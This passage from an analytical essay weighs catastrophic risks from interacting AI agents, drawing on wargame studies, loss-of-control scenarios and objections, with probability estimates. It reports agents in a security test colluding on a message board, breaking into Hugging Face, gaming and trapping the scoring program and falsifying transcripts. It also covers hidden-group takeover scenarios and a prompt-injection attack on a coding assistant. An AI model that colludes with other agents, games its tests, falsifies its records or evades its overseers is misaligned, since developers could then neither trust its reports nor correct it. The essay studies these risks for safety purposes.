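The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that made a concession could expect to lose territory. The game also replaced some nuclear actions at random with more extreme ones, to imitate accidents. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and two of those were accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that one of Payne's charts counts the accidents as GPT-5.2's own actions. Payne makes clear elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme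 action both times.

Models are much less aggressive when they only have to answer a question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country they were advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

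These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of all games would include at least one attack. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent. The difference may come from having an opponent, from the rules of his game or from the models he chose.

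The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or attack and sometimes something milder. The models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Without answers from human experts to the same questions, we can't tell whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

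Other simulations have shown less escalation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulated crises. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds and diverged later, but their reasoning mostly stressed stability and cooperation. In a game described in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own goals and avoided war in the first two rounds. How much models escalate may therefore depend on whether the designers give them something to win.

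Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think people read too much into these games. Military planners use wargames to learn how people make decisions, but a game between models provides data only about models. Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible explanation for the models' aggression. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions where officials express their doubts rarely become training data.

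Despite this criticism, the games are still relevant to a government that wants to know what its model might recommend. But the model in a game makes the decision itself, while a real adviser makes recommendations to people who know more about the situation and are afraid of nuclear war. None of these studies measured how often real leaders would follow such advice.

| Step | Evidence | What could interrupt it |
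|---|---|---|
| Armed forces use models to prepare assessments and options | Observed | Rules on where staff may use them |
| Models on opposing sides react to each other and escalate | Shown only in tests, and not in all of them | Joint tests, including with deadlines |
| Leaders follow the advice without enough checking | Conjectured | Independent human advice, asking the model several times |
| The fighting kills large numbers of people | Observed without agents in conventional wars | Direct contact between leaders |

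The strongest safeguard is that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues answer that models may still shape the assessments and options those people see. That weakens the safeguard, but a leader would still have to choose the nuclear option. A conventional war could start with much less deliberation and would easily exceed the threshold of 50 deaths.

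### Sudden loss of control

People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A lasting loss of control would require a group of agents that people couldn't stop, perhaps because it had copied itself to servers its developer didn't know about, or because it controlled systems that nobody dared to switch off.

Hu and Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under human control, argued in August 2026 that groups of agents pose an indirect risk of takeover. They also expect AI companies to soon prevent most persistent coordination between agents. If Hu and Mallen are right, the danger is greatest before that happens.

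Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation builds loosely on their argument. He thinks groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, partly because an agent with a modest goal can usually achieve it alone. An agent that wants a lot of computing power or access is more likely to get stuck and look for help. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck on their tasks.

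A group's goals might also change after it forms. A member that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others to pursue it, so the goal may spread. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the incident is evidence against it because that group's aim stayed narrow.

He also argues that the groups that survive clean-ups will tend to be the persistent ones. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Suppose 1,000 groups form, and 100 of them are persistent enough to have a 50 per cent chance of surviving each clean-up, while the other 900 have a 10 per cent chance. After two clean-ups, about 25 persistent groups and 9 others would remain. The persistent groups' share would have risen from 10 to 74 per cent, but the total would have fallen from 1,000 to 34. Clean-ups therefore make things worse only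 if the surviving groups can grow again. A persistent group also doesn't have to be ambitious, since it could keep coming back just to cheat on tests.

Anderson argues that a developer can't show its model is safe just by testing for a harmful goal that the model secretly pursues everywhere, which is the kind of goal many discussions of AI takeover assume. In his view, a model can behave well almost everywhere and badly in one kind of situation. If thousands of copies meet that situation together, for example because they all work on the same program inside an AI company, they may all misbehave at the same time. He admits that this would be less dangerous than if the copies had planned it together, but he thinks AI companies underestimate the danger. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses misbehaviour that depends on the situation, and he considers its assessment of current risks broadly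 reasonable.

Groups of agents may also behave worse than their members would alone. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than a single agent using the same model. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post about the Hugging Face incident, suggests that reading the group's messages may have led agents to see themselves as parts of the group. Other research has found that a model's idea of what it is can shift during a conversation, but nobody has shown that this happened in July.

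| Step | Evidence | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to work separately make contact | Observed, during security tests | Isolating tasks from each other |
| Hundreds of them join in the same misconduct | Observed once, during a security test | Monitors that run on a different model and compare agents |
| The group takes up a lasting and ambitious goal | Conjectured | Shutting the group down early and resetting its members |
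| It gains computing power, money or access that people can't take back | Conjectured | Spending caps, short-lived passwords, control over servers |
| People can't shut it down | Conjectured | Shutdown systems that no agent can change |

Hu and Mallen's expectation has some support. OpenAI's security review in the autumn looked for ways that isolated agents could communicate, and companies have a strong commercial reason to stop their own agents from breaking into other companies. Preventing contact would be much harder once companies deploy agents that have to communicate to do their jobs, and monitors would then have to distinguish harmful plans from ordinary teamwork.

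A group of today's agents may also struggle to pursue a plan for months. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that each request an agent sends to its language model has to describe what has happened so far, and over a long run this description becomes cluttered. The agent could then lose track of what it was trying to do. But agents can store plans in files, and the group that attacked Hugging Face restored its message board after losing it. Better memory would reduce this obstacle.

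### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted.

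They compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it can ignore them. Similarly, a government that taxed a few AI companies and relied on agents to run its offices would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt.

People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and agents that write most of what people read could influence how people vote. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it, as when an official gives a task to an agent because it is faster and cheaper. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they might no longer have the skills or the political power to do so.

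Competition between agents could make this happen sooner. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that keep fishing come home with a full catch. The next time, fewer boats will turn back. Laws and reputations give some protection to people who show restraint, but agents don't have these protections yet. Even if one developer trains its agents to heed such warnings, they may lose business to agents that ignore them.

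Suppose unrestrained agents start with 10 per cent of a market, and their share grows by 10 per cent a month relative to that of restrained agents because customers like their results. After two years they have just over half the market. But if marketplaces catch and expel one in eleven of them each month, their share stays at 10 per cent. Enforcement can therefore be imperfect, as long as it cancels out the advantage of ignoring the rules.

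Some tests suggest that restraint can put an agent at a disadvantage. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost all four of its games against other models, though the rules favoured escalation. In Vending-Bench, the more honest Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, partly because it made more mistakes. But GPT-6 Sol usually won without joining a cartel, so an agent can win by being better at its job. Real customers may also avoid a company whose agents have a bad reputation.

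| Step | Evidence | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments hand more decisions to agents | Observed | Keeping people in charge of important decisions |
| Less restrained agents win business from restrained ones | Shown only in tests, with mixed results | Fines, reputations, expulsion from marketplaces |
| Institutions come to need people much less | Conjectured | Taxes and ownership rules that share the income widely |
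| Institutions stop responding to what people want | Conjectured for AI, with oil states as a partial precedent | Elections, courts, measuring how much influence people still have |
| People can no longer reverse the process | Conjectured | Keeping human skills and the legal power to withdraw agents |

One reply is that this would take years, so people would have time to notice and object. They would still own companies and elect governments, and agents faithful to them could warn them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property matter only as long as institutions respect them, and that noticing a problem doesn't help if every company or country would lose by acting alone. Climate change shows that people can see a slow problem clearly and still respond too late to prevent it, but also that a slow response can reduce the harm.

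Such failures could become catastrophic even if agents operated under rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, but nobody to be able to settle disputes between platforms. This would deal with problems like that of the fishing boats within each platform, but the platforms' owners would make the rules. von Thun adds that a personal agent that knows its user's preferences and can access their bank account and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. If people can't easily switch to a competitor, they lose one of the simplest ways to correct a company, so he suggests requiring agents to work with rival services and act in their users' interests.

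## Objections that the risk is small, and the replies

Every route from a failure between agents to a catastrophe includes at least one step that is only conjecture. Sceptics doubt those steps for different reasons, so a good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because a new ability has little effect until someone builds a product around it and organisations change how they work. Electricity did little to raise productivity until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

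AI is adopted most slowly where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

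If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody will soon put agents in charge of a power grid or a hospital's live systems. By the time someone does, engineers will have added fail-safes and automatic cut-outs like those that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash. They also expect customers and regulators to punish carelessness. For example, the cautious self-driving car developer Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence.

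Narayanan and Kapoor allow for important exceptions. Their argument excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover models that escalate a war. They also accept that markets may fail to punish harm that is hard to trace. A car crash can be traced to a manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to people, and regulators have been slow to act. Damage caused by interactions between several companies' agents is more like the social media case, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, markets handle it badly.

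Kapoor and Narayanan narrow the claim further in later work. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so they base their case about misuse on society's ability to withstand attacks, not on slow adoption. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

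Adoption has also been fast in software development, which affects many other fields. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, although people still decide what to build, check the code and answer for it. A hospital that uses no agents still installs software that agents helped to write, so avoiding agents protects it only if people check that software properly.

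Agents can also gain dangerous access without any institution granting it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that began with hidden instructions to Cline, an AI coding assistant. Thousands of computers ended up running OpenClaw without their owners' consent. OpenClaw is an agent that can control other applications, and it had full access to each machine. By contrast, the organisations that Reid and colleagues spoke to still gave their customer-facing agents narrow tasks.

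Slow adoption makes some routes to catastrophe less likely for years, especially those where agents run essential services. It protects less where programmers, private users or criminals can give an agent access on their own.

### Small losses that people could repair

The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious public incident so far, did limited damage. The intruders stole passwords and other credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, datasets or software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that monitoring software built on a language model helped detect the attack. The company then used agents to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. This incident and the experiments in which a short warning stopped most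 self-spreading instructions may make it seem that ordinary precautions work.

But if catastrophes are rare, a few years without one say little about how rare. Suppose each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

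(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is small. By the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n days, its daily rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For two years, or 730 days, that limit is 0.41 per cent a day, or an average of 1.5 catastrophes a year. Counting hours instead of days gives the same yearly limit, because the limit per hour is lower but there are more hours in a year. Ruling out a rate of one per century this way would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

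The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, so it does not imply that 1.5 catastrophes a year are likely. A clean record is still some evidence of safety. If someone starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, two years without one should lower their probability for the 20 per cent figure from 50 to about 40 per cent.

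Inferring future safety from a clean record assumes that next year's agents will be like last year's, but agents change too fast for that. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that fully autonomous cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them, so a clean record from before February largely reflects less capable agents.

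The number of agents is also growing. Even if agents had completed a billion interactions without a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate could still be three per billion. At ten billion interactions a year, that rate would mean 30 catastrophes a year.

The trials may not be independent either, because one group's failed attempts can make a later group more likely to succeed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who helped to investigate the July attack, described an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to break into with easier ones. She didn't see any of them succeed. According to OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old message board days later, built on the earlier work and succeeded.

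The record is probably incomplete too. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents hacked another company. The agents also falsified at least 96 of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues studied, so those transcripts showed different commands from the ones the agents had run. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that a few agents briefly considered telling a person what was happening, but none did.

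Human intervention worked in July, with some luck. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that such restrictions give attackers an advantage. The outcome is reasonable evidence that a capable technology company can recover from this kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that a hospital could, or that a company could recover from an attack by agents that try to stay hidden from people.

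### Better models may cooperate better

If newer models work together better, the problem may shrink even if no one tests them together. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 ended nearly all its conflicts in a truce, and it was also best at spotting false reports and at using facts that only one member of a group knew. These are large improvements over models released only months earlier.

Yet Anthropic warns that making agents more intelligent, or making each one behave well, doesn't automatically lead them to coordinate. It argues that people cooperate partly because of institutions that took a long time to develop, such as courts and reputations, which agents still lack. A single change to a model's character can't replace those institutions, because agents need to be suspicious in some situations and trusting in others. An agent receiving false reports should doubt its sources, but one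 in a group discussion should listen to a lone member with new evidence. Making agents more sceptical in general would help the first agent but make the second more likely to dismiss that evidence.

This warning is somewhat stronger than Anthropic's data support, because the most capable model did best at several kinds of cooperation. But the models that made peace most often also sometimes locked the others out first. The results support the hope that miscoordination will decline, though they come from one developer's models.

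A lower failure rate may not mean fewer failures. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could come to outnumber all interactions that involve people. If better models halve the failure rate per interaction each year while the number of interactions quadruples, the number of failures still doubles each year.

Better cooperation also makes unsanctioned coordination more dangerous. Platformer reports that after reading about the July attack, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. Cotra's account gives some support to his worry. Coordinator agents told others when to wait and when to attack so that they wouldn't interfere with each other. Certain agents controlled access to shared resources, and the rest mostly obeyed when told to stop. Dozens to hundreds of agents worked on each of several projects to deceive the program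 that scored their tests.

In one project, an agent would set a trap in its answer file that sent information about the scoring program to the message board when that program opened the file. Submitting an answer ended the agent's own run, so only other agents could benefit. Many of these agents expected to fail anyway, because they believed the scorer would reject any agent that had seen a leaked answer, so their participation is weaker evidence of loyalty to the group than it appears. The agent that invented the scheme backed out of a more elaborate version when its own turn came.

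Even if altruism was rarer than it looked, the group worked together far more effectively than the agents that tried to build a fantasy game. Better coordination would reduce everyday accidents between agents but make a group with a harmful aim harder to stop. Anderson adds that accounts of the July attack will almost certainly end up in future models' training data. He doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but repeated incidents could make each new generation of models more inclined to form such groups.

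### Single agents and human misuse may matter more

Many security specialists think the July attack has a simpler explanation. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames how OpenAI ran its tests, and warns that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing security threats. A Lawfare commentary criticises OpenAI for describing the attack as something other than negligence or a badly configured sandbox. If these critics are right, stricter containment of each agent would have prevented the attack without any multi-agent analysis.

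Misuse by people may also be the larger danger. Schneier on Security calls AI cyberattack "the new normal" and argues that defenders should have the most capable models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who named dangerous capabilities among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years. MIT Sloan's account of the study gives examples such as people using AI to design biological weapons or hack into systems. A single agent could help with either, so a developer with a limited safety budget might do more good by testing agents one at a time.

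Misuse and harm from groups overlap more than this suggests. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to find an employee's personal details, write a convincing email and then exploit the stolen password. A model asked only to write the email can't distinguish phishing from marketing, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps. They conclude that defences have to be outside the model. The same reasoning supports looking at what several agents do together, because attackers can split a campaign into harmless-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 hackers did.

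Reid and colleagues concede that none of the failures they discuss is entirely new. But they argue that agents fail faster and on a larger scale, and that people have fewer chances to catch the errors before they compound.

Whether multi-agent safety analysis deserves more money depends on how dangerous failures between agents are and how much work they already receive, compared with other risks. Suppose misuse and single-agent faults are ten times as dangerous as failures between agents but already receive fifty times as much work. If doubling the work on either problem would remove the same share of its danger, an extra dollar spent on multi-agent analysis does about five times as much good as one spent on misuse and single-agent faults. But multi-agent analysis may be less effective than this assumes, since it is better at finding small, repeated failures than rare, large ones. If it is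 only a tenth as effective per dollar as assumed, the extra dollar does half as much good as one spent on the other risks.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but researchers have given opinions. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of AI safety and security research by multiplying specialists' ratings of their importance and tractability. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly, as did evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which accounted for six of the ten most promising approaches. The specialists apparently thought both were worth pursuing. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of ten principles for managing agents, alongside narrow permissions, traceable identities and human oversight. Most of the other nine principles would make single agents safer as well as groups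 of agents.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to spend most of a safety budget on joint analysis, but some spending is still justified, especially as developers have done very little of this analysis so far.

### Identical copies in artificial settings

Dan Shipper, who runs the technology publication Every, says in its *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that the July attack was unsurprising because the model was unusually persistent, it lacked the normal safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI had asked it to break into software. The test also contributed to the attack. Cotra says the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Cotra also says OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying even when a task looked hopeless. Almost all the agents on the message board had impossible tasks.

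Most agents in the test never joined the board. OpenAI started tens of thousands, and about 1,200 made contact. This is reassuring about how a typical agent behaves, but a small minority was still enough to attack another company.

The laboratory experiments have a different weakness. Most of them put copies of one model together, and Anthropic itself expects more variety in ordinary use.

However, some of these artificial conditions also occur in ordinary use. Companies accidentally give agents impossible tasks when a file is missing or an account lacks the right permission. If one task in 1,000 were impossible, a company that gave its agents ten million tasks a day would have 10,000 stuck agents, about as many as in OpenAI's test. Those agents would usually have the safeguards that OpenAI had removed and might have no shared message board, so this comparison shows only that stuck agents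 could be common.

The experiments can also either overstate or understate the risk. Copies of one model may repeat each other's mistakes, but they may also find it easier to understand each other and resolve conflicts. Researchers often leave out both people who could settle a dispute and outsiders who would profit from making it worse. The objection is strongest against forecasts based on laboratory failure rates. To answer it, researchers would have to run rival developers' models together on ordinary commercial tasks, with the usual safeguards switched on.

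### Why estimates of the whole risk differ so much

If a catastrophe requires five steps, someone who gives each step a 50 per cent chance and multiplies gets 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Someone who gives each step a 20 per cent chance gets 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of only 2.5, but their totals differ by a factor of almost 100.

The number of uncertain steps matters as much as their probabilities. In security tests, for example, agents have already taken two of the five steps in the route to a sudden loss of control, by making contact without permission and joining in the same misconduct. If those two steps count as certain, the chance of all five happening is 12.5 per cent when each of the other three has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.8 per cent when each has a 20 per cent chance. But counting them as certain assumes that they would also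 happen in commercial use.

Multiplying this way is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each figure is the chance of a step once the earlier ones have happened. Steps that share a cause aren't independent. For example, fierce competition and poor monitoring would make agents more likely to make contact, more likely to pursue a harmful aim together and less likely to be caught.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to be careless or careful. In careless conditions each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, and in careful conditions each has a 20 per cent chance. On average, every step still has a 50 per cent chance. But the probability of all five is

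½ × 0.8^5 + ½ × 0.2^5 ≈ 16 per cent,

which is more than five times the 3 per cent that comes from multiplying the averages. Each step that happens is a sign that conditions are careless, so the chance of the next one rises, from 50 per cent for the first step to 68 per cent for the second and almost 80 per cent for the last.

One step can also make later ones less likely. An early failure may alarm people into taking precautions, as the July attack led OpenAI to rebuild parts of its testing system. If the first step has a 50 per cent chance but reduces the chance of each later one to 25 per cent, the chance that all of them happen is only about 0.2 per cent.

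| Assumption about the five steps | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| Independent, 50% each | 3% |
| Independent, 20% each | 0.03% |
| Careless or careful conditions affect every step | 16% |
| The first failure puts people on their guard | 0.2% |

The chance of a catastrophe by one route is also only part of the total risk. If there are five independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 per cent. It is lower if the catastrophes tend to happen together.

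Such results depend so heavily on guesses that some researchers would rather not use them at all. *The newsletter at a glance* lists a July 2024 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They describe such estimation as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Their criticism applies to reassuring figures as much as to alarming ones. The arithmetic still helps two people find where they disagree, since they can compare their figures step by step.

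### Published judgements of the size of the risk

Ajeya Cotra gave one of the most alarming assessments. In an August 2026 post quoted by Platformer, she wrote that the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was giving her personal view, not METR's.

Cotra was comparing the attack with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. She was not giving a 50 per cent probability of a takeover. She thought another jump of similar size could lead agents to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, and expected the most capable agents to be able to do this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to agents, the group might gain control of the company's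 AI development, and eventually of systems that governments and armed forces depended on.

The details of the attack can support Cotra's view or a milder one. Within about four hours, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. They then spent five days trying to hide their cheating from a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. That much effort is worrying, but the aim was trivial, and the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the people investigating them. The later steps in Cotra's scenario remain conjecture. They also share causes, since a hidden group that recruits a better model makes every later step easier. Multiplying separate guesses at each step's probability would therefore understate the danger.

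Her scenario begins inside a developer's laboratory, so it is only partly about commercial release. Testing how a shopping agent deals with other companies' agents would do little to prevent such a scenario. Analyzing the developer's own agents together might do more.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. He doubts that they set up a lasting hidden group there, but he thinks the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

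Developers have not dismissed the danger. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, said after the investigation that no laboratory has a robust solution to these problems. Anderson broadly accepts the conclusions about present risks in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but thinks the report underestimates the chance that large numbers of agents will fail together in the company's most sensitive work. He expects many of the report's arguments to stop holding as models become more capable and developers train more agents to work in groups.

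TechInformed describes a February judgement in the International AI Safety Report about whether AI systems could carry out attacks alone. That judgement gives no probability of a catastrophe caused by interactions between agents.

Noetel reports the largest relevant survey, which ran in three rounds in late 2025, before the July attack. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far above the California thresholds.

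These figures are hard to take literally. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The experts may have counted the same disasters under several headings, in which case the overall chance would be much lower.

The form of the question may also have raised the answers. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people may hesitate to give any level almost no points. The group's chart of the results shows averages, which a few very worried experts can raise considerably. If 90 of 100 experts gave a catastrophe one point and the other ten gave it 91, the average would be 10.

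Multi-agent risks are one of the 24 kinds, but the combined result for 18 of them gives no separate estimate for multi-agent risks. The category also covers harm from agents regardless of what their developers tested beforehand. None of these surveys separately estimates the risk of releasing commercial agents without multi-agent safety analysis, or how much of that risk the analysis would remove. So there is no published expert figure for *p* − *q*, the difference that determines whether delay is worthwhile.
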